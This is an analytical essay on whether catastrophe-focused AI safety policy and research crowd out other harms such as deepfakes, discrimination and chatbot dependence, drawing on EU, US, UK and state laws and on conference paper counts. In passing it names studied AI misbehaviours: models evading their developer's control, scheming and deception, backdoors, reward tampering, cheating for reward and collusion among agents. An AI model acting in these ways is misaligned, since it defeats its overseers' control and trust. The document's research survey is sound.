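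However, the directive gave member states until June 2027 to change their laws, and its offense covers making fake images public but not selling an app that creates them. By the Commission's own test for new bans, other EU laws had left this gap open, and it had been visible since at least 2024.

The quick correction also owed a lot to luck. The yearly review had not led to a ban, and the faster route through Annex III could not be used for a harm outside its eight areas. Legislators could act within months because they happened to be considering a bill to amend the AI Act for other reasons. A separate proposal might have taken much longer, since the original Act took more than three years. EDRi objects that this shortcut skipped proper consultation with the people affected, though a fuller process would have left the tools legal for longer.

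The omission from the Act was therefore avoidable, but the case for crowding out is weak. Sexual deepfakes did not lose attention when the AI Act became the EU's main framework for AI. Legislators were writing the directive during the same years, and several regulators had powers to act when the scandal broke. The framework may still have caused some delay, because member states cited the fact that the list was new as a reason not to add to it.

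### Risk tiers in other countries

Other legislatures have borrowed the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk, but usually not the whole structure. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, and requires labels on AI-generated content. It has no list of banned practices, so like the original EU Act, it does not ban AI-generated fake nudes. But South Korea had already dealt with them through criminal law. After a 2024 scandal over Telegram groups, it made even possessing or watching sexual deepfakes a crime.

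Colorado's 2024 law was narrower. As passed, it aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, and did not address sexual images. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In 2025, it also passed a separate law that lets people sue over fake intimate images of themselves.

Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024 that would ban some uses and classify others as high-risk, but the lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025. The Senate's text would ban AI systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, a prohibition the EU did not add until 2026. The Senate's text has no equivalent ban for fake nudes of adults.

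## What governments in the United States and Britain adopted

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its federal rules on AI are spread across defense bills, executive orders and agency guidance, and the states have passed several hundred laws. No single text shows which harms American officials recognize, so researchers at MIT and Georgetown University used a language model to read about a thousand texts.

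### A thousand documents and 24 kinds of risk

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, rules and standards kept by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Mylius, Slattery and colleagues classified more than 950 of them in a pilot study, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025). They first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET, and then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. An update in April 2026 covered more than 1,000.

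In the updated version, the model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk, and a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures. A 3, or "good coverage", means the document describes measures and clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. The document has to address the risk itself, so a bill that sets up an oversight board doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might fail.

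The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, reports that the most covered risks in the update were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed counts for the 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

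| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Unreliable performance | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Overreliance on AI, including emotional dependence | 82 (12%) | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |
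| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

These numbers suggest that fear of catastrophe has not taken over federal policy. Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI that pursues its own goals, the scenario behind most warnings of extinction. Dangerous capabilities appear more often than discrimination, but almost as many documents treat discrimination in detail as treat dangerous capabilities in detail. According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, the April update found that few documents single out frontier models.

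The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related texts that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them from the annual defense bills. Security was the most common risk they addressed, often in the older sense of protecting military systems and their supply chains. Some texts labeled "safety" were meant to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously without GPS. Texts addressing risks (features of a system, such as bias) were about twice as common as texts addressing actual harms to people or infrastructure.

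### What the counts leave out

AGORA often lists sections of a bill as separate documents, so one defense bill can count many times. Hung and colleagues give every document the same weight, so a flood-forecasting law's section on a research fellowship counts as much as a major executive order.

Many of the texts have no legal force. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only 43 percent of the documents in the full dataset that the model classed as binding law had been enacted, while 46 percent were defunct and the rest were still proposals. The counts are therefore better evidence of what politicians wrote about than of what the law requires.

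The model also tended to report coverage where there was none, especially when a document used the language of governance. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the high count for governance failure was unreliable because the model misapplied the category. The researchers have since changed the scoring, but the initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way.

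AGORA mostly excludes general laws, which is its most serious limit for the question of crowding out. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject women because of their sex, whether a manager or a program makes the decision, but the Act never mentions AI. Leaving out general laws can make a sector such as finance look less regulated than it is. In a survey of 272 experts, the median rating for the finance and insurance sector was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector. Hung and colleagues point out that finance is already heavily regulated, so fewer AI documents may mention it because existing rules cover it. They add that AI could still create risks that general financial rules do not fully address.

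### How much a single framework covers

The 24 risks come from a related project, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; updated 2026), which collected 74 published frameworks and taxonomies of AI risk and extracted 1,725 entries from them. The frameworks covered between one and 20 of the 24 kinds of risk, with an average of only eight. Multi-agent risks appeared in 7 percent of the frameworks and the welfare of AI systems in 3 percent.

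Federal documents cover even fewer risks, averaging just under four each, with about one covered in detail, based on counts from Hung and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair to Congress, because nobody expects a section on flood forecasting to address discrimination, whereas a general framework of AI risks that lists only a third of them leaves out a lot. A company that uses one such framework as its checklist will miss most of what the other 73 frameworks contain.

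Together, the 74 frameworks cover all 24 kinds of risk, partly because Slattery and colleagues built the categories from the frameworks. A harm that every framework missed would not appear on the list. The categories can also hide a harm that people do recognize. Fake sexual images share a category with fraud, blackmail and plagiarism, so readers cannot tell from that category's count how many documents deal with such images.

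### Two California laws of autumn 2025

California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the autumn of 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). On September 29, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risk and succeeded the vetoed SB 1047. He signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on October 13, following the suicides of teenagers who had confided in such chatbots.

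| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | No minimum; the duties concern suicide and self-harm, sexual material shown to minors, and users who mistake a chatbot for a person |
| Who must act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties falling on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California |
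| Main duties | Publish and follow a frontier safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers | Keep and publish a protocol on suicidal users, disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind minors to take breaks |
| Enforcement | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

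SB 53 also restricts which causes of harm count. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a model led hundreds of hospitals to give worse care to Black patients, the harm would not qualify, however many people died, unless one of those causes was also involved.

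*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) addresses harm to individual users. It forbids an operator to let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. A user harmed because an operator had no such protocol could sue without waiting for an official to act.

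But the law addresses only part of what worried the parents who sued OpenAI and Character.AI. An operator might well be complying even if its chatbot gave a lonely adult the number of a crisis line every evening and still encouraged the person to see nobody else. The closest the law comes to regulating emotional dependence is to require a reminder every three hours to take a break, for users the operator knows to be minors. The law's scope is also uncertain. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that makers of general-purpose chatbots may struggle to tell whether it applies to them.

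The same legislature therefore recognized both kinds of harm in one session. Neither law displaces the other, since both state that their duties add to those under other laws. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that lawmakers who adopt a catastrophe framework stop recognizing smaller harms, though a series of deaths and lawsuits had made the chatbots hard to ignore.

SB 53's provisions for review could entrench the gaps in the harms it covers. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and so which companies the law covers. The law provides for no such review of its definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the harms it covers.

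### State laws by subject

Counts of state AI laws differ because there is no agreed definition of an AI law. For 2025, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* (MultiState) gives 144, up from 99 in 2024. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports 159, from a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

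MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* reports that 67 of the 144 laws, nearly half, restricted making or sharing deepfakes. That made deepfakes, a harm the EU's risk tiers had missed, the most common subject of AI law in American states. It also describes a Texas law that requires apps and websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. Only 28 of the 144 laws placed duties on private companies, and most of those were limited to one industry or use.

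| Subject | Laws enacted in 2025 | Laws enacted in 2026, to July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws (Brennen) | 159, of which 121 by July 1 | 109 |
| Deepfakes (MultiState) | 67 | No comparable count |
| Companion chatbots (Brennen) | 2 | 14 |
| Safety frameworks for frontier models (Brennen) | 2 | 0, with a bill passed by the Illinois legislature |
| Use of AI by health insurers (Brennen) | No comparable count | At least 6 |

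Laws on frontier models are the closest state equivalent of company safety frameworks, and they are rare. California and New York passed theirs in 2025. The Illinois bill would add yearly audits by outside firms. Meanwhile, chatbot laws spread to eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic-controlled ones. Brennen also counts 28 new data center laws, several meant to keep household electricity bills from rising or to control water use. Those laws deal with environmental and economic effects of AI that federal texts barely mention.

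Protection against algorithmic discrimination has fared much worse. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection in 2026. Colorado passed the leading law in 2024, postponed it, and then substantially cut back its scope. This is one of the few cases where protection against a harm clearly shrank after a legislature adopted it.

Frontier safety is hard to blame for this, since neither of the two states that had passed frontier laws had given up a discrimination law to do so. Legislators had also begun to lose interest in broad laws of every kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* describes a shift during 2025 from framework laws like Colorado's toward narrow ones for particular uses and technologies. A law about chatbots and children is easier to explain and has fewer opponents than one that makes every bank, landlord and employer assess its software.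 Pressure from Washington may also have mattered.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted against a moratorium on state AI regulation (Jackson 2025, *We're from the Government and We're Here to Help*). An attempt to put a similar provision into the annual defense bill also failed that December.

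President Donald Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. According to Brennen, it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order also listed subjects that federal preemption should not cover, including child safety and data centers, and states have since been active in both areas.

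A framework could plausibly crowd out harms through its list of exemptions, because a legislator with time for one AI bill has a reason to choose a subject that will not bring a federal lawsuit. Brennen thinks the order may have shaped which laws states passed, but that both subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway. The number of states that had enacted AI laws by July 1 fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. However, 61 percent of Republican-controlled states and 69 percent of Democratic-controlled ones had acted, so Republican states do not appear to have simply obeyed the president. States with more broadband money at stake were not clearly less likely to act.

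Federal agencies followed in March 2026, when the Commerce Department assessed state AI laws and the Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement on when federal law overrides state rules that require changes to "truthful AI outputs", according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would let federal law override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

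The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law by late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, which also describes a court fight over Colorado's law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move on preemption since December 2025. The state laws therefore mostly remain in force, though under some threat.

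Federal preemption would be the most literal form of crowding out, because one framework would legally remove others. The protections lost would depend on the statute's wording. A statute limited to frontier models might end SB 53, which by its own terms gives way to federal law, but leave chatbot and deepfake laws in place. A statute covering all AI systems could remove protections against harms Congress never considered.

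### The British institute's change of name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In announcing it, the government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The institute did some of this work, and its early findings, published in February 2024, included biased results from AI systems.

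On February 14, 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The department said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

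Kyle's remark was largely accurate. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biological, cyber and software engineering abilities, but not bias. Any shift away from bias had probably mostly happened before the announcement, as the institute got used to testing new models to release deadlines.

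The new remit also covered harms short of catastrophe. The institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and the announcement named AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as one of the team's main subjects. Misinformation was no longer a listed priority, but the institute's researchers continued some work on it as part of their research on influence over people. In 2025 they published experiments with nearly 77,000 British participants on how well chatbots change political opinions. Techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

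The department did not say in its announcement who would take over the work on bias. Britain's Equality Act 2010 still applies to an employer or a bank that uses a biased model, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce it. A lawyer can challenge a biased decision once a company has made it, but the commission does not have the early access to unreleased models that would have let the institute look for bias before release.

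### The American institute's change of name

The US AI Safety Institute, also announced in November 2023, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to a White House fact sheet, the institute would write technical guidance for regulators on subjects including privacy, harmful algorithmic discrimination and watermarks for AI-generated content.

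On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement that did not mention discrimination, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. He told the center to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems.

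The center remains active, and AI Law Wiki reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined its program for early access to models in May 2026. The center once promised to work on discrimination as well as weapons, but it no longer works on discrimination. Its remaining subjects closely resemble those in company safety frameworks, so the case for crowding out looks strong at first sight.

### Whether security or politics removed bias

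A competing explanation is that the Trump administration opposed diversity programs and what it regarded as censorship by technology companies. It might have removed bias and misinformation from federal AI policy even if capability thresholds had never existed.

If the focus on catastrophic risk led governments to stop addressing bias, the topic should have disappeared mainly from the work of bodies that had to choose between it and weapons testing. If political opposition was the cause, the topic should also have disappeared from documents where no such choice arose, and officials should have given ideological reasons.

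In the United States, the evidence strongly favors politics over crowding out as the explanation for why the government dropped other harms. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide for organizations of every kind. The framework has no capability thresholds or release dates, so mentioning discrimination in it took nothing away from work on weapons. An executive order issued the same day as the plan was titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The December order on state laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and said the ban might force models to produce false results.

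Safety also lost standing. Vice President JD Vance opened a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 by saying he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and four months later the U.S. AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name. If the safety framework had been pushing other concerns aside, we would hardly expect it to lose standing along with them.

Some work on falsehoods continued where it suited the new priorities. In September 2025 the renamed center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The center could evidently still measure misinformation, so technical difficulty does not explain why the subject was no longer on the list.

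The safety framework may still have influenced what was left, because when officials wanted a short list of concrete-sounding risks unrelated to diversity, companies and the two institutes had already written one. The list also lasted. Brennen notes that the administration later restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds, even though it opposed state laws on frontier models.

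Britain's decision is harder to explain. Its Labour government was not campaigning against diversity policy and left the Equality Act in place. It cited the seriousness of the risks, which fits the first explanation. But the announcement paired bias with freedom of speech, an odd choice for a body that tests models for weapons risks. It also came three days after the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. A wish to stay close to Washington may have affected the wording. That motive is hard to separate from the official one, and both may have been real.

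Britain's equality regulator kept its powers, but in the United States the same political movement weakened enforcement of discrimination law, the alternative way of recognizing harm from AI. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group. Biased software usually discriminates in this way, since few developers instruct a program to reject women. People can still bring private lawsuits. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, to proceed as a nationwide collective action over alleged discrimination against people aged 40 and over.

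## What AI conferences published from 2020 to 2025

Academic research is easier to compare over time than government policy, because computer scientists publish much of their work at yearly conferences that list every paper they accept. Anyone can count the papers on discrimination or privacy before and after AI safety became popular.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They argue that AI safety has come to dominate the assessment of AI while ignoring anti-Black racism. They also stated which results would count against this argument, such as a rise in research on race at the conferences where safety papers appear.

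### How Silva and Oduro sorted the papers

Four of the ten conferences cover machine learning, including NeurIPS and ICML, and three cover language processing. The other three cover ethics and society, and the best known is FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. These three are small and published only 2.5 percent of the papers.

A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because a later step could remove papers included by mistake but could not recover any that had been left out. This left 8,374 papers. A variant of the same model then read those again with much longer instructions and dropped any paper in which ethics or safety was only a side note. That left 4,226 ethics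 papers and 2,182 safety papers. The variant also recorded each paper's subject, methods and evidence, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, and how it treated race.

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by having Gemma 4, a model from a different family, label samples of the papers. The two models' labels matched 98 percent of the time on whether to keep or drop a paper. They matched 85 percent of the time on whether a paper treated ethics or safety as more than a side note, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. Kappa was 0.91 for whether a paper named Black communities.

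One author also judged all 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original label in 96. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so shared mistakes could remain. The models also were not given the full papers, so a paper that discusses race only in its later pages would not count.

### Whether safety papers displaced ethics papers

The simplest test of crowding out is whether ethics research declined as safety research grew. Safety papers increased 38-fold in five years, but the conferences also nearly tripled in size, so each field's share of papers matters as much as its count.

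| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers as a share of ethics and safety combined | 90% | 49% | |

If ethics research had grown only as fast as the conferences, they would have published about 920 ethics papers in 2025. They published nearly 300 more than that. By this comparison, ethics research made up a growing share of papers in the years when safety research began growing rapidly.

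The combined total grew sevenfold, from 352 papers to 2,495, or from 5 to 12 percent of all papers the conferences accepted. Ethics fell from nine-tenths of that total to just under half, as the last row shows, and a critic could cite this as evidence of crowding out. But among all accepted papers, only those on neither subject lost share, so this resembles Häggström's case of a growing pool.

Including the ethics conferences in the count could obscure a fall in the ethics share elsewhere, since they exist to publish ethics papers and safety researchers seldom submit to them. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, 836 of 19,701 papers in 2025 (4.2 percent) were about ethics and 1,255 (6.4 percent) were about safety. Silva and Oduro say the ethics share there fell to that level.

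Despite that fall, ethics almost certainly had a larger share of papers in 2025 than in 2020, even at the machine learning and language conferences. In 2020 the ethics conferences published only 138 papers, so at least 180 of that year's 318 ethics papers appeared at the other conferences. Those conferences published 6,808 papers in all, so their ethics share was at least 2.6 percent. It was probably about 3 percent, because roughly 85 percent of the papers at ethics conferences over the six years counted as ethics.

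Ethics papers peaked at roughly 5 percent of all papers at these conferences in 2023 and 2024, judging from rounded figures for the two halves of the period, then fell to 4.2 percent in 2025. If the share had stayed at 5 percent, there would have been about 150 more ethics papers in 2025. Safety's share rose from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 4.0 percent in 2024 and 6.4 percent in 2025, so the timing is consistent with safety crowding out ethics.

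This is the best sign of displacement in the data, but it is weak. A single year's dip could have other causes, including the growing political hostility to diversity-related research that Silva and Oduro mention. The count also leaves out workshops, journals and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where some ethics work appears. A safety paper rarely displaces an ethics paper directly, because the conferences keep accepting more papers. The two kinds of work may still compete for researchers' time, which is more limited, but a list of accepted papers does not show what researchers would otherwise have written.

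The growth in safety papers also had little to do with catastrophe. Three subjects made up 72 percent of them: interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422); and training models to behave as intended (398). Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, were about control of untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

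Because each paper had only one main subject, some of those listed under interpretability may have been motivated by fear of losing control of AI. Companies and institutes also publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities as reports, which Silva and Oduro did not collect. But if safety papers did push out ethics papers at these conferences, the safety papers responsible were mostly about how models work and how to break them.

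Some subjects are neglected within ethics research too. Fairness and privacy accounted for 65 percent of the ethics papers, while 58 papers (1.4 percent of the total) dealt mainly with labor and data work and 33 (0.8 percent) with environmental and societal impact. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML were about privacy. Hagendorff had found the same gaps in ethics guidelines by 2019, before the boom in safety research, so the boom cannot have created them.

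### Harm to people, and race

Silva and Oduro also found that almost 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics (scores calculated by a computer), compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. About 1 percent of safety papers studied people and 0.4 percent audited a system, compared with about 10 and 5 percent of ethics papers. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

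Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Six mentioned it only as a dataset attribute, and none of the eight named Black communities. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers in either class that made race a central or substantial topic. More than half of them, 139, appeared at the three small ethics conferences. The language conferences published 85, and the machine learning conferences published 30 among their almost 53,000 papers.

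Silva and Oduro interpret these results using the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity in general. In their view, AI safety does the same when it counts some harms as catastrophes and racial harm as mere bias. They conclude that this distinction depends on "whose harm is at stake", not its severity.

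Their definitions produce part of this pattern. They define safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They chose this definition because it resembles the one in company safety frameworks. They define ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, and they count papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem for advanced models.

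Under these rules, a paper that tests whether a chatbot gives worse legal advice to people with names common among Black Americans normally counts as ethics. The remaining safety papers will therefore seldom discuss race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the sorting of race research into ethics is "partly true by construction" and say that they do not rest their argument on it.

This problem affects the finding about harm to people most. Ethics papers mention such harm more often because that is close to how Silva and Oduro define ethics. They also told the model not to count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people, so a paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could count as mentioning no harm to people.

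The findings about where papers were published depend much less on the definitions. A paper on race was far more likely to appear at FAccT than at NeurIPS, however it is classified. The finding that safety research grew also depends less on the definition, because Silva and Oduro applied the same one in every year. Safety's lead over ethics in 2025 is less certain, because the gap was only 69 papers across all ten conferences and the models often disagreed about which papers to confirm. The lead was 419 papers at the machine learning and language conferences, a gap that is harder to explain by mislabeling.

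The finding that race is nearly absent from safety papers also partly holds up. The sorting rule removes papers that are mainly about bias, but a safety paper can still mention race in a sentence. 91 safety papers evaluated harm and trustworthiness in general, a category that explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs, and none of them made race a substantial topic.

Silva and Oduro also recorded the vocabulary that papers used for racial harm, separately from the papers' class. Only three of the 254 papers on race described the harm in terms of safety. The model had access to each paper's class when it judged the vocabulary, so the two measures are not fully independent. But some of the papers that didn't describe the harm in terms of safety were about safety tools. Researchers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to remove it, can harm speakers of African American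 English, and they published these findings as ethics.

The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24 to 0.34 percent of all accepted papers. The number that named Black communities rose from 7 to 24, slightly faster than the conferences grew. Silva and Oduro have good evidence that safety researchers left out a harm, but their own figures suggest that other researchers kept working on it.

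### Who writes papers with whom

If other researchers study the harms that safety researchers omit, it matters whether the two groups work together. Roytburg and Miller (2026) examined co-authorship between the two groups in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, many of which Silva and Oduro also used. They searched the papers for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject.

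This left 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller labeled 2,874 of them pure safety and 2,959 pure ethics because they contained terms from only one list. The other 609 were mixed. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking people who had written together.

In this network, 83 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same field, compared with about 50 percent if two groups of similar size mixed at random. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 74 percent were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68 percent. Both are lower than the overall figure because each cross-field collaboration is counted in both fields' percentages but only once in the total.

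The division between people is probably less sharp than it appears from these numbers. About half of the 4,564 authors had terms from both lists in their papers. The three percentages are almost exactly consistent with a network of only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left these mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each to one group.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the links between safety and ethics research depend on a few people, and they conclude that the exchange between the fields is fragile. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of these chains, and the top 5 percent were on 88 percent.

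Their comparison weakens this conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, the top 1 percent were still on 53 percent of the chains and the top 5 percent on 86 percent. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general, with some prolific authors connecting almost everyone.

Distances in the network give a similarly mixed result. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps, fewer than the 21.5 percent expected by chance. But an appendix to Roytburg and Miller's preprint shows that only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within that distance. By that measure, ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

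The fact that researchers in two fields seldom write together doesn't show that one field is displacing the other. Both fields can grow at the same time, as these two did. The separation does make it less likely that a finding in one field changes practice in the other, but co-authorship is only one way for findings to spread. People who build language filters can also read FAccT papers.

### Why the counts of safety research differ

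*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of 383 papers by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, describes a much broader safety literature than Silva and Oduro do, who see it as centered on language models and their inner workings. Kasirzadeh later used the review to argue that safety research is not mainly about extinction. She and Gyevnár searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added influential papers that the search had missed and kept only papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI.

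Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the results into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as when a program misreads a blurred image or learns from mislabeled data. The smallest covered undesirable behavior, including AI systems that cheat to obtain their reward, and it included the few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering work on aircraft, medicines and power plants.

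The search terms made a broad result likely. Statisticians and engineers used the word "robust" long before anyone talked about AI safety, so a search for it will find many papers by people who would not call themselves safety researchers. Silva and Oduro would classify most work on noise and outliers as reliability research. Each side defines safety in a way that favors its argument, though both are open about their definitions.

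| Study | Where the papers came from | What counted as safety | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Main tracks of ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 2,182 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025, including workshops | The same subjects, plus robustness and explanation more generally | 2,874, plus some of the 609 mixed papers |
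| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Two academic databases and influential papers, to November 2023 | Any general work on safe, robust or aligned AI with safety as a motive | 383 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | The 2025 collection, extended with work from 35 laboratories and researchers, to July 2025 | The same criteria, with many more preprints | 1,780 |

Silva and Oduro measured how much the definition matters by comparing their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that both had classified. The labels from Silva and Oduro's first step matched for 81 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but for only 27 percent of those they called safety. That step classified almost a third of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as reliability and another third as general machine learning.

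Researchers thus broadly agree on what counts as ethics research but disagree widely on what counts as safety research. This disagreement matters less for the question of crowding out, which depends mainly on whether ethics research shrank. A broader definition of safety would change the safety field's measured size in 2020 and its growth rate, but it would have much less effect on the number of ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213.

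### Problems that both fields study

In the larger study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare the 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from FAccT and another ethics conference. The study can show which problems the fields share, but not which field is growing faster, because the collection method made the two sets nearly equal in size.

Injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision came up almost entirely in ethics papers. Hidden "backdoors" in models, tampering with the signals that reward an AI system, and collusion among AI agents came up almost entirely in safety papers. Papers in both fields raised concerns about models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Researchers in both fields also studied how to learn what people value and build it into a model.

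Researchers in the two fields usually worked on these shared problems separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, it classed 72 as placing the two fields' concerns side by side with little discussion, 59 as trying to connect them, and 32 as attacking the other field's approach.

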